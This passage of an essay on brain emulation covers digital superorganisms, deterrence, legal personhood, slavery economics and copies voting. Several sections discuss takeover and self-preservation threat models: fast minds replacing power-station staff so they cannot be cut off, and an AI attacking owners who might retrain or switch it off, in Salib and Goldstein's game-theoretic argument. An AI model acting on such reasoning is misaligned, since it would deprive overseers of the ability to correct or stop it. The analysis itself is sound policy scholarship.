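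Competition would then favor superorganisms. In the market Hanson describes, an emulated worker's wage just covers the rent on her computer. If a superorganism gets 5 percent more work out of the same machine, it can offer up to 5 percent more rent, and workers who object to deletion can no longer afford to run. A superorganism could also profit from its own improvements without relying on lawsuits. A company that sells improved emulations has to worry about piracy and about the emulations copying themselves until wages collapse, but members of a superorganism would hold back from excess copying because they all want the group to do well.

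A country could outlaw superorganisms, but Shulman expected a ban to slow its economic growth a lot. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms might soon be strong enough to disarm the rest.

### War, policing and treaties

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Individuals who care about their own survival would consider that a disaster. For a superorganism, it would be "no worse than the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs", since the survivors could build new computers and fill them with copies. If its population doubled every month, it would recover in a little over three months.

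The example leaves out any third power that might attack while the winner was at a tenth of its strength. Shulman also supposes that the spoils of war would pay for the new computers, but a strike that completely destroyed the other side might leave little besides land and minerals. Even so, he identifies a real problem with deterrence, which works only on leaders who fear losing what retaliation would destroy. Emulated minds might fear retaliation less even if they didn't belong to a superorganism. Hanson noted in 1994 that a recently backed-up soldier needn't fear death, though he saw no clear military consequences beyond cheaper labour and the dangers of sudden change. Biological humans in either country would have no backups, so a war that their rulers regarded as an interruption could kill them permanently.

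Control at home might change even more. A general who wants to seize power today needs many people to obey. If an illegal order needs 50 officers, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of obeying, all 50 will obey only about 8 percent of the time. If the officers are copies in the same mental state, they will tend to make the same choice, so the chance that all 50 obey is close to 95 percent. They would also be a very strong safeguard if the person copied was someone who would refuse. Shulman suggests that a government could staff its army, police and civil service with fresh copies of one loyal person, and even assign one copy to watch each resident. It could use them to uphold a liberal democratic constitution or to create an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

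In Shulman's hopeful case, two countries that distrust each other want a treaty to ban a dangerous technology. Each fears that the other will cheat and that foreign inspectors will spy. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams containing copies from each ruling group. They would run inside a program whose code everyone could read, which would protect them from tampering. All the members would see the same evidence, and each could alert the world to a violation through a separate channel. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code. The program would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they would forget any military secrets they had seen.

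This would improve on existing arms control because human inspectors can't forget on demand. A country could open its laboratories without giving away its defences. Shulman thought such arrangements might eventually join many superorganisms into a singleton able to restrain the competition that worried Bostrom. Biological humans would gain from that only if the inspectors' instructions included protecting them, so Shulman wanted people to select, test and cultivate the earliest emulations for benevolence.

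### How large a superorganism could grow

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepted that creatures with the same values can coordinate somewhat better, and that all the workers doing one kind of job might be copies of a single highly trained emulation. But he saw no reason to expect this to extend to an entire civilisation. In nature and business, strong loyalty is common in small units and much rarer in large ones. Teams usually have more unity of purpose than firms, and firms more than nations.

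He suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that engineers could install everywhere at little cost. Values may instead be closely connected to everything else a mind learns. A copy that spends years selling insurance will learn things that a copy designing bridges doesn't, and their priorities may change along with their skills. Finding and correcting those changes could be expensive.

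Constantly replacing copies from one saved state would prevent this drift, but Hanson thought it would also greatly reduce innovation. There may be no way to merge what the insurance seller and the bridge designer have learned into a single mind. Without one, the group would have to use a copy that was reasonably good at both jobs, and specialists would beat it at each. He also pointed out that people have long been evolving to be loyal to their teams, so pushing loyalty further might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

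Hanson thought property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more easily. Farmers who couldn't grow enough used to starve, and efficient farms spread without those farmers having to love their competitors. A copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Emulated minds would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other families, and applying the same rules within a family would take little extra effort.

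Hanson's reply is convincing about most of the economy, where jobs differ and people improve by doing them, but less so about armies and police forces. Guard duty is much the same everywhere, shifts are short, and a government may care more about loyalty than new ideas. His alternative also needs somebody to enforce contracts. If a society of independent emulated traders hired its police from a superorganism because nobody else was as reliable, the superorganism could control most of the society's armed force even if it did little of the society's work.

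Such a force would have one serious weakness, because whatever fooled one copy would probably fool them all. An enemy who stole a guard could try a million lies on her, resetting her memory after each one, and then use the most successful lie on every guard in the country at once. Shulman's loyalty tests would be just as useful to the thief. A stolen negotiator would be nearly as valuable, since the other side could rehearse the talks with her until it knew the lowest offer she would accept.

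### Whether anyone can protect the computers

Computer security would therefore affect the balance of influence much more than it does now. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. It considers emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing power, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing power is easy to steal.

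A thief who takes over someone's computer today might use it to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. With emulation, the thief could use it to run another worker or soldier. If a group of 1,000 emulated minds buys the computers it needs and doubles every month, it reaches a billion in about 20 months, and other people can anticipate it. If the group steals computers instead and doubles every day, it gets there in 20 days. None of the economic limits on copying would apply, because its members wouldn't have to earn wages or repay loans. A government that feared this might attack a rival before the rival's emulations could spread into the government's own machines.

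Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on whether people can secure the computers that run emulations. If they can, publishing the research should make emulation safer, because many groups could run emulations and inspect the code, and no single group would have a secret lead. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, publication could give the technology to whoever is best at breaking into computers. Eckersley and Sandberg lean tentatively towards thinking the computers can be secured, and so towards open scientific methods and free software. The worry that emulation research speeds up other AI applies especially to published work. However, Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* describes a workshop where Sandberg and Koene concluded that the research might not help other AI very much.

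Eckersley and Sandberg, like Hanson, expect an earlier arrival to be more gradual and therefore safer. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) suggests how abrupt a late arrival could be. He simulated 100,000 futures in which emulation had to wait for fast enough computers, a way to scan a brain and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan. In 56 percent of the futures, computers were the last to be ready. A million dollars, roughly the price at which he thought an emulation could compete with a human worker, would then run one emulation at most. In most of the other futures, neuroscience was last, and computers had kept improving in the meantime. A million dollars could then run hundreds of emulations in many cases and billions in extreme ones, or a smaller number of very fast ones.

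Sandberg warned that his inputs were largely his own guesses, but the general point doesn't depend on them. It has become more relevant since 2014 because companies have built huge data centres for other kinds of AI. If neuroscientists worked out how to emulate a human brain several decades from now, a thief would have far more computers to steal.

Recent experience only partly supports the hope that defenders will win. During 2025 and 2026, AI systems became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Defenders use the same systems to find flaws first, and they have the advantage that they can fix the code. But fixes can take months to reach every machine, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't been updated. Nobody yet knows which side will gain more in the long run, so an emulation project that began now could not assume that its computers were safe.

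Emulated minds would want security for their own sake, and Hanson expected the danger of piracy to make them somewhat paranoid. Some might insist on physical bodies with skulls that would self-destruct if anyone broke in, and without strong cryptography they would hesitate to travel as data over a network. Christiano's *Secure homes for digital people* (2021) describes a way to rewrite a digital person's code so that she would control her own surroundings and nobody could copy or rewind her without permission, not even an enemy who had the code. This would be very expensive with current cryptography, but he expects the cost to fall far enough for some digital people to afford it.

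As long as biological humans guard the data centres and run the power stations, they can cut the power to minds that think 1,000 times faster than they do, and encryption can't prevent it. The fast minds would have plenty of time to prepare for that, and their best option might be to replace the power company's human staff by offering to work for less pay.

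## Legal standing: emulated minds as property or as voters

No country's law today lets an emulated mind sign a contract and keep its wages, so it could not take a power worker's job by accepting lower pay. It would be software belonging to whoever ran it, and that owner could hire it out, alter it or delete it. Giving emulated minds full equality would end this ownership, but it would also let anyone able to copy one create enough voters to form a majority.

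### The law in 2026

A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. It doesn't need a mind, and companies have been legal persons for centuries. At least three American states have passed laws to keep AI out of this category: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's statute lists artificial intelligence alongside plants, bodies of water and the weather. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and stop them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. In Europe, the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", but it had turned against the idea by 2020.

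An emulated woman could argue that these laws don't apply to her, because she is a human being on new hardware. But something that isn't a legal person can't bring a case, so a biological human would have to sue on her behalf. Campaigners tried this for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that the procedure for challenging unlawful detention protects only human beings.

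A person who is emulated might lose her property when her brain is scanned. Most American states count a person as dead once her whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, and a scan that slices the brain would meet that test. Her house would pass to her heirs, while the file containing her mind might belong to the company that paid for the scan. She would also struggle to earn money by writing. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2025 that American copyright protects only works with a human author, so anyone might be free to reprint any books she wrote as an emulation.

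Software may get some benefits of personhood indirectly. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that someone could found a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Even if they did, the company rather than the program would own the property, and somebody else could still own the program.

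### What an owner could do

Sandberg pointed out in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) that the ethical questions begin before anyone emulates a human. He proposed treating emulated animals as we would the real ones, so a researcher who wouldn't hurt a mouse without good reason shouldn't hurt its emulation either. He worried that anyone with access to the computer could erase or change an emulated person, and he shared Hanson's worry that a thief could copy one undetected.

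Abuse need not leave a trace either. An owner could save an emulated clerk's state at nine in the morning, then run her at 1,000 times human speed and torment her until six in the evening. She would experience about a year of torment. He could then restore the nine o'clock version, who would have no injuries and no memory of the abuse. The only evidence would be the computer's records, which he could delete. He could also get her consent to a job by restoring her after each refusal and asking again until she agreed.

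In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) don't think informed consent is enough to protect digital minds. Even without trickery, one unusually compliant person could agree to everything and be copied into a huge exploited underclass. They also note that software piracy could amount to kidnapping. They want society to be able to see what happens on any computer that could hold such minds, including privately owned ones, and suggest something like the services that protect children from abuse.

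Sandberg proposed giving emulated people strong privacy, and either legal protection for the hardware they run on or ownership of it, since it is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help. These two proposals conflict to some extent, because a computer that nobody can inspect protects its owner, whether that is the emulated person or someone abusing them.

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Bartlomiej Chomanski (2022) doubts that officials would do this job well. He imagines a genie who offers a man, Balthasar, the chance to give a frozen embryo a decent life. The child will have an indestructible implant that only Balthasar can use to change her personality or kill her. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but must refuse if people there enjoy cruelty. Real people fall in between, as do the inspectors and legislators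 who would supervise them. He cites studies in which child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, which is discouraging for Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion.

Chomanski would rather have protection agencies compete for emulated customers, who could leave an agency that served them badly. Agencies would have a financial reason to look for mistreated minds, because each would be a potential customer. Countries could also compete for emulated minds, offering good treatment in return for taxes. For emulated cats and dogs, which can't sign contracts, he suggests letting people sue on the animals' behalf and keep part of the damages.

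A market for protection would do little for the minds in most danger. An emulated clerk whose wages barely cover her computer can't buy much protection, and a copy run secretly in somebody's basement can't shop around at all. Competition would work better for minds that had money and could move to another computer, though they would first need the legal right to leave.

### Whether slavery would pay

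Caplan expects emulated minds to be enslaved, partly because he doubts that courts would see them as human. The humans who make them would choose whom to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and could choose slavery. He thinks an employer's only selfish reason not to do so is ignorance of what workers can do. For example, an employer may not know whether a slave who drafts six contracts a day is working as hard as she can or hiding that she could draft ten.

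In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan expects people to treat emulated minds worse than animals and more like characters in a videogame. An employer could learn how much an emulation can do by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death reasons to excel, then threaten every other copy with horrible pain for doing less. Caplan sees little reason for this to change later, since docile workers wouldn't rebel and kindness would cost more as the number of workers grew. He doesn't believe emulations would be conscious, so he would consider this a great outcome.

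Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* divides slavery into separate powers over a person's actions, income and pain. An owner who uses all of them can get a man to row a galley or pick cotton. Complex work depends on motivation, so owners of skilled slaves usually left them more freedom and sometimes let them keep part of what they earned. Hanson's *Oarsman Pay Parable* adds that slaves in households, cities and artisan trades suffered fewer beatings than field slaves, and some eventually bought their freedom. Hanson expects most emulated work to be complex. An investor who wanted a return on an emulated copy could lend it money and collect the repayments, without controlling its working day.

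Caplan answered that Stalin's and Hitler's governments freely used pain on forced labourers, and he considered Soviet nuclear scientists a powerful example of skilled work under coercion. But he accepted that such workers' productivity was normally low. His test on a few dozen copies would also work much better for jobs that stay the same. It might show how many standard contracts a lawyer can draft in a day, but not how soon she could find a way to save a failing company.

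Hanson's historical evidence is weaker than his argument about skilled work. He wrote that slaves were usually a minority, about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) responded that some of Hanson's review was "simply wrong" and other parts were disputable. The 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves among about twelve million people in the slave states, or roughly a third, so a society can evidently function with a much larger share of slaves than Hanson's figure implies.

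Hanson also makes an argument from profit. As he told io9, "slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence", and it was higher wages that attracted slavers. An owner's yearly profit from one slave is

π = v − h − m

where v is what the slave's work sells for, h is the cost of keeping the slave alive, and m is the cost of guarding and supervision. If an emulated lawyer's work sells for $150,000 a year and her computer costs $30,000, an owner can make up to $120,000 a year from her. Once competition has brought the price of her work down to $30,030, he can make at most $30. A reader commenting on Hanson's post added that supervision costing a tenth of a percent of a worker's output would then use up the whole surplus.

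This argument is fairly convincing about an economy full of emulated minds, but it also implies that slavery would pay best at the beginning, when wages were still high and laws would probably be least ready. Hanson expects the first emulated people to have some protection because scanning would destroy their brains, so he reasons that either they expect decent treatment or someone is killing them against their will. That protects a successful lawyer in her fifties who can negotiate terms, provided somebody enforces them after her death. It does much less for the promising young children he expects to follow her.

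Low profits would not deter people with other motives. Hanson told io9 that thieves might torture a stolen copy to extract secrets, and that a credible threat to do so could give them great power over the original. A free mind that couldn't find work could cut its costs by running more slowly, but an owner could delete a slave whose work no longer paid for her computer.

### Copies at the polling station

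If the law gave every emulated mind a vote, one mind could become the majority of the world's voters very quickly. After n days of doubling daily, the number of copies is

N = 2ⁿ

If one emulated person and every copy were duplicated once a day, there would be about 8.6 billion of them on day 33, more than the number of biological humans. The world's AI computing capacity in 2025 could have run only about 1,000, so the doubling would have stopped on day 10. If they could vote, even that many could decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the American presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

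Hardware would limit the number of emulated voters less than the number of emulated workers, because a copy needs to run only briefly to vote. Computers that can run 1,000 minds at once could run 24,000 copies for an hour each in a day. If polls stayed open for 30 days, 720,000 copies could vote. If stored copies remained citizens, their owner could run them again for the next election.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate their production. The problem arises even if the copies vote sincerely, because a million emulations of one committed socialist would all vote as she does without bribes or instructions.

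### Who would have the stronger claim

Votes would also decide who received public money, and emulated minds might have a good moral claim to most of it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The energy needed to keep one human alive for a year could then run 120 digital minds for the same time. If there weren't enough energy for everyone, this would be a powerful reason to favour the digital minds.

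In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more happiness out of everything than we do that utilitarians would have to give it all we have. Shulman and Bostrom think the word "monster" is unfair and instead use "super-beneficiaries" for beings that gain far more well-being from a given resource than humans do. They distinguish being a super-beneficiary from having a higher moral status, which would make a being's interests count for more even if it gained no more than we do. Many philosophers deny that any status above a human's is possible.

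Emulated minds could become super-beneficiaries partly by being numerous, needing few resources and living faster than humans. If energy use rises in proportion to speed, then in the example above, the energy that sustains about eight humans for a year would let one emulated mind experience 1,000 years of life in that year. This speed matters to people who think we have duties only to those who already exist. They can deny any duty to create another billion happy minds, but they would find it harder to refuse an existing mind that asks for more years of life.

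Engineers could go further by redesigning minds to enjoy life more. A few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal brings a comparable benefit, so evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. A designed mind could have pleasures as intense as those pains. It could also have wishes that were easy to satisfy, such as wanting there to be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers measure well-being by knowledge, friendship or achievement, and digital minds might surpass us in all of these too. A faithful emulation would start with ordinary human feelings and wishes, so this part of the argument applies only to minds that someone has altered.

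On a simple utilitarian view, humans should hand over everything to the super-beneficiaries and die out if they are no longer useful. Most people reject that conclusion, and many moral theories say that nobody may take one person's property just because another would enjoy it more. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary principles lead to similar problems. Suppose a government pays each of 100 million citizens a basic income of $10,000 a year, and ten billion emulated minds then become citizens. If the total budget stays the same, everyone gets $99 a year. That is plenty for a mind whose computer costs $1 a year, but a human can't live on it. Dividing the money according to need doesn't help, since a payment that supports a human for a day might support an emulated mind for a year.

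The government could pay humans more than equally deserving emulated minds, or limit how many emulated minds are created. Shulman and Bostrom are uneasy about the first option because people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression. States favour their own citizens over needier foreigners, but this is a weak precedent for favouring humans, because an emulated nurse who works in the local hospital belongs to the community more than a stranger abroad does. An argument that humans deserve more because they hold power would no longer apply once they lost it.

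Shulman and Bostrom test a restriction on emulated minds by asking whether we would accept it for biological humans in the same position. If people could put garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would surely step in, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to raise each child or by issuing a fixed number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, a constitution might require them to share one vote with their duplicates. Rules like these would treat emulated minds differently because they can copy themselves, not because they run on computers.

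Shulman and Bostrom also think a compromise over resources could satisfy nearly everyone. Super-beneficiaries might get 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and humans could be extremely rich if digital minds made the economy large enough. The economy would have to be 10,000 times larger before a 0.01 percent share equalled everything humans have now. That would take about 13 months at one doubling a month, 20 years at Hanson's cautious rate of one every 18 months, and two centuries at today's rate of one every 15 years. At today's rate, accepting the deal early would leave humans far poorer than they are now. In their 2023 paper, Shulman and Bostrom mention a more generous share for today's humanity, such as 10 percent.

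### Changing how votes count

A constitution could let each family of copies share votes in several ways. In the City of London, businesses already appoint voters in local elections based on how many people work for them. A firm with 50 workers gets ten votes, and a larger firm gets one more for each additional 50. In 1946, the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose suggested giving countries in a world assembly votes in proportion to the square root of their populations. The table applies these rules to copies.

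| Rule | Votes for a family of one million | Day on which a family that doubles daily passes eight billion votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 1,000,000 | 33 |
| City of London scale | 20,009 | 39 |
| Square root of family size | 1,000 | 66 |
| One vote per family | 1 | never |

Only a fixed number of votes per family removes the incentive to make copies for political reasons. But it would give a million copies who had lived apart for decades, with different jobs and friends, no more say together than one biological human. They would have good reason to claim to be separate families. Under the square root rule, a family of a million could also gain by splitting, since two equal halves would have 1,414 votes in total instead of 1,000. Whoever decided when a copy had changed enough to count as a new person would have great power over elections.

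In his published debate with Hanson, Hughes suggested a legislature with one chamber based on personalities and the other on bodies, which would avoid having to choose between the two. Biological humans would dominate the first chamber, because there are billions of them and each is a separate personality, while copies of emulated minds could dominate the second. If laws had to pass both chambers, each group could block the other's proposals.

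A mutual veto preserves whatever law is already in force. If emulated minds were property when the two chambers first met, humans could keep them that way. Emulated minds, in turn, couldn't repeal any existing law that protected human savings. The two sides might also fail to agree on anything new. Northern Ireland's power-sharing government needs the main parties of both communities to take part, and it did not function for about five of the seven years before February 2024. An emulated mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience five years of deadlock as 5,000 years.

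Governments could instead limit the number of new voters. A country might admit a fixed number of new emulated citizens each year, or make copies wait 18 years for the vote, as children do. The wait would have to be measured in calendar years, because a mind running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 18 years in less than a week. A limit on voters would be easier to enforce than a limit on workers, because a copy can work in secret but has to appear on an electoral register before it can vote. But most emulated minds might never live long enough to qualify, which would leave a large part of the population without a vote.

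### Property without a vote

Emulated minds could have the right to earn money, own the computers they run on and sue, without the right to vote. Companies and most foreign residents already have roughly this legal status. These rights would protect emulated minds from many of the dangers of being property. An emulated clerk who owned her hardware could refuse a job, move her file elsewhere and take an abuser to court.

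Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that such rights would protect humans too. They consider capable AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. At present the owners of such a system may switch it off or retrain it, which gives it a reason to attack them before they can. Its owners, expecting this, have a reason to act first. The table shows the problem with illustrative payoffs, the humans' first and the AI's second.

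| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans and the AI each get more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1, although each would get 3 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein argue that a ban on mistreating AI wouldn't change the dilemma much, because neither side would lose enough by breaking the peace. But if an AI can make contracts and keep what it earns, both sides can profit from a series of small deals, and a side that attacked would lose all the later ones.

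Peace is then the better choice for a side if

g / r > G

where g is its yearly gain from trade, r is the rate at which it discounts the future, and G is what it could gain by attacking. Suppose a family of emulated minds gains $1 billion a year by trading with humans and could seize land worth $10 billion from them. At a discount rate of 5 percent, future trade is worth $20 billion, so the family keeps the peace. At 45 percent, which is the return in Hanson's cautious model, it is worth only $2.2 billion. The amounts are invented, but rapid growth makes any attack with a quick payoff more tempting, because the spoils can be reinvested.

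The gain from trade could also disappear. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, but that leaves little to gain from human labour once machines are cheap and plentiful. Humans would still have land and shares to trade, but these are the same assets an attacker would want to take.

Another objection is that the balance of force would change. An AI too weak to win this year might trade peacefully, save its earnings and be strong enough in ten years. Humans who foresaw this might attack while they still could, which is the outcome the rights are supposed to prevent. Salib and Goldstein's argument is most persuasive when each side can hurt the other and both have useful things to sell. That may describe the early years of emulation, and a peaceful start would give people time to agree on something more durable.

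Property rights are also insecure for people who can't vote. In 1913 California barred immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship, most of them from Asia, from owning farmland. The law targeted Japanese farmers, who could not vote against the legislators who passed it. Some kept farms in the names of their American-born children, who were citizens. Emulated minds might similarly ask biological friends to hold property for them, or spend heavily on lobbying. A rich minority without votes can influence a legislature, so denying emulated minds the vote wouldn't leave all political power with humans.

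### Giving control away

Humans might lose control by voluntarily granting emulated minds full rights, with each step a reasonable response to the one before. A widow's emulated husband might remember their wedding and beg her not to let the company delete him. She and others like her could persuade a legislature to ban deletion. The ban would do little for him if he couldn't pay for his computer, so the next law might let him keep his wages. He would then pay taxes with no say in how the government spends them, and refusing him a vote would look increasingly unfair.

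Caplan would doubt the first step, since he thinks people lose sympathy as soon as they learn that something is a machine. That seems more plausible for a stranger's emulation than for a husband's. Emulated people could also gain rights without much sympathy. A judge might decide that an existing law against slavery covers them, or a small country might offer them citizenship for the tax revenue, as Chomanski hopes. Once they had money and votes, their rights would be very hard to take away.

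Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds were an enormous majority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to control both welfare payments and the law of property. They could harm humans without hating them. They could share the values of the people they were copied from and still notice that one human costs as much to keep as 120 of them. A legislature that couldn't fund both might well choose computers for millions of its own voters over a human hospital.

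Human values also give societies reasons to spend money protecting people and animals that are expensive to support. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to protect humans and would pass this wish on to later generations. They admit that shaping a mind's wishes in advance might be wrong, as many people think it would be wrong to engineer a child's. One of their replies is that a programmer has to give a new mind some wishes, so she may as well choose good ones.

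That reply doesn't work for brain emulations, because an emulated nurse already has the wishes of the nurse whose brain was scanned. To make her more loyal to biological humans, someone would have to alter her, which is one of the abuses emulated minds would want rights to prevent. A government could instead license the copying only of people who already care about protecting others, though their copies might feel differently after a few hundred years of living among themselves.
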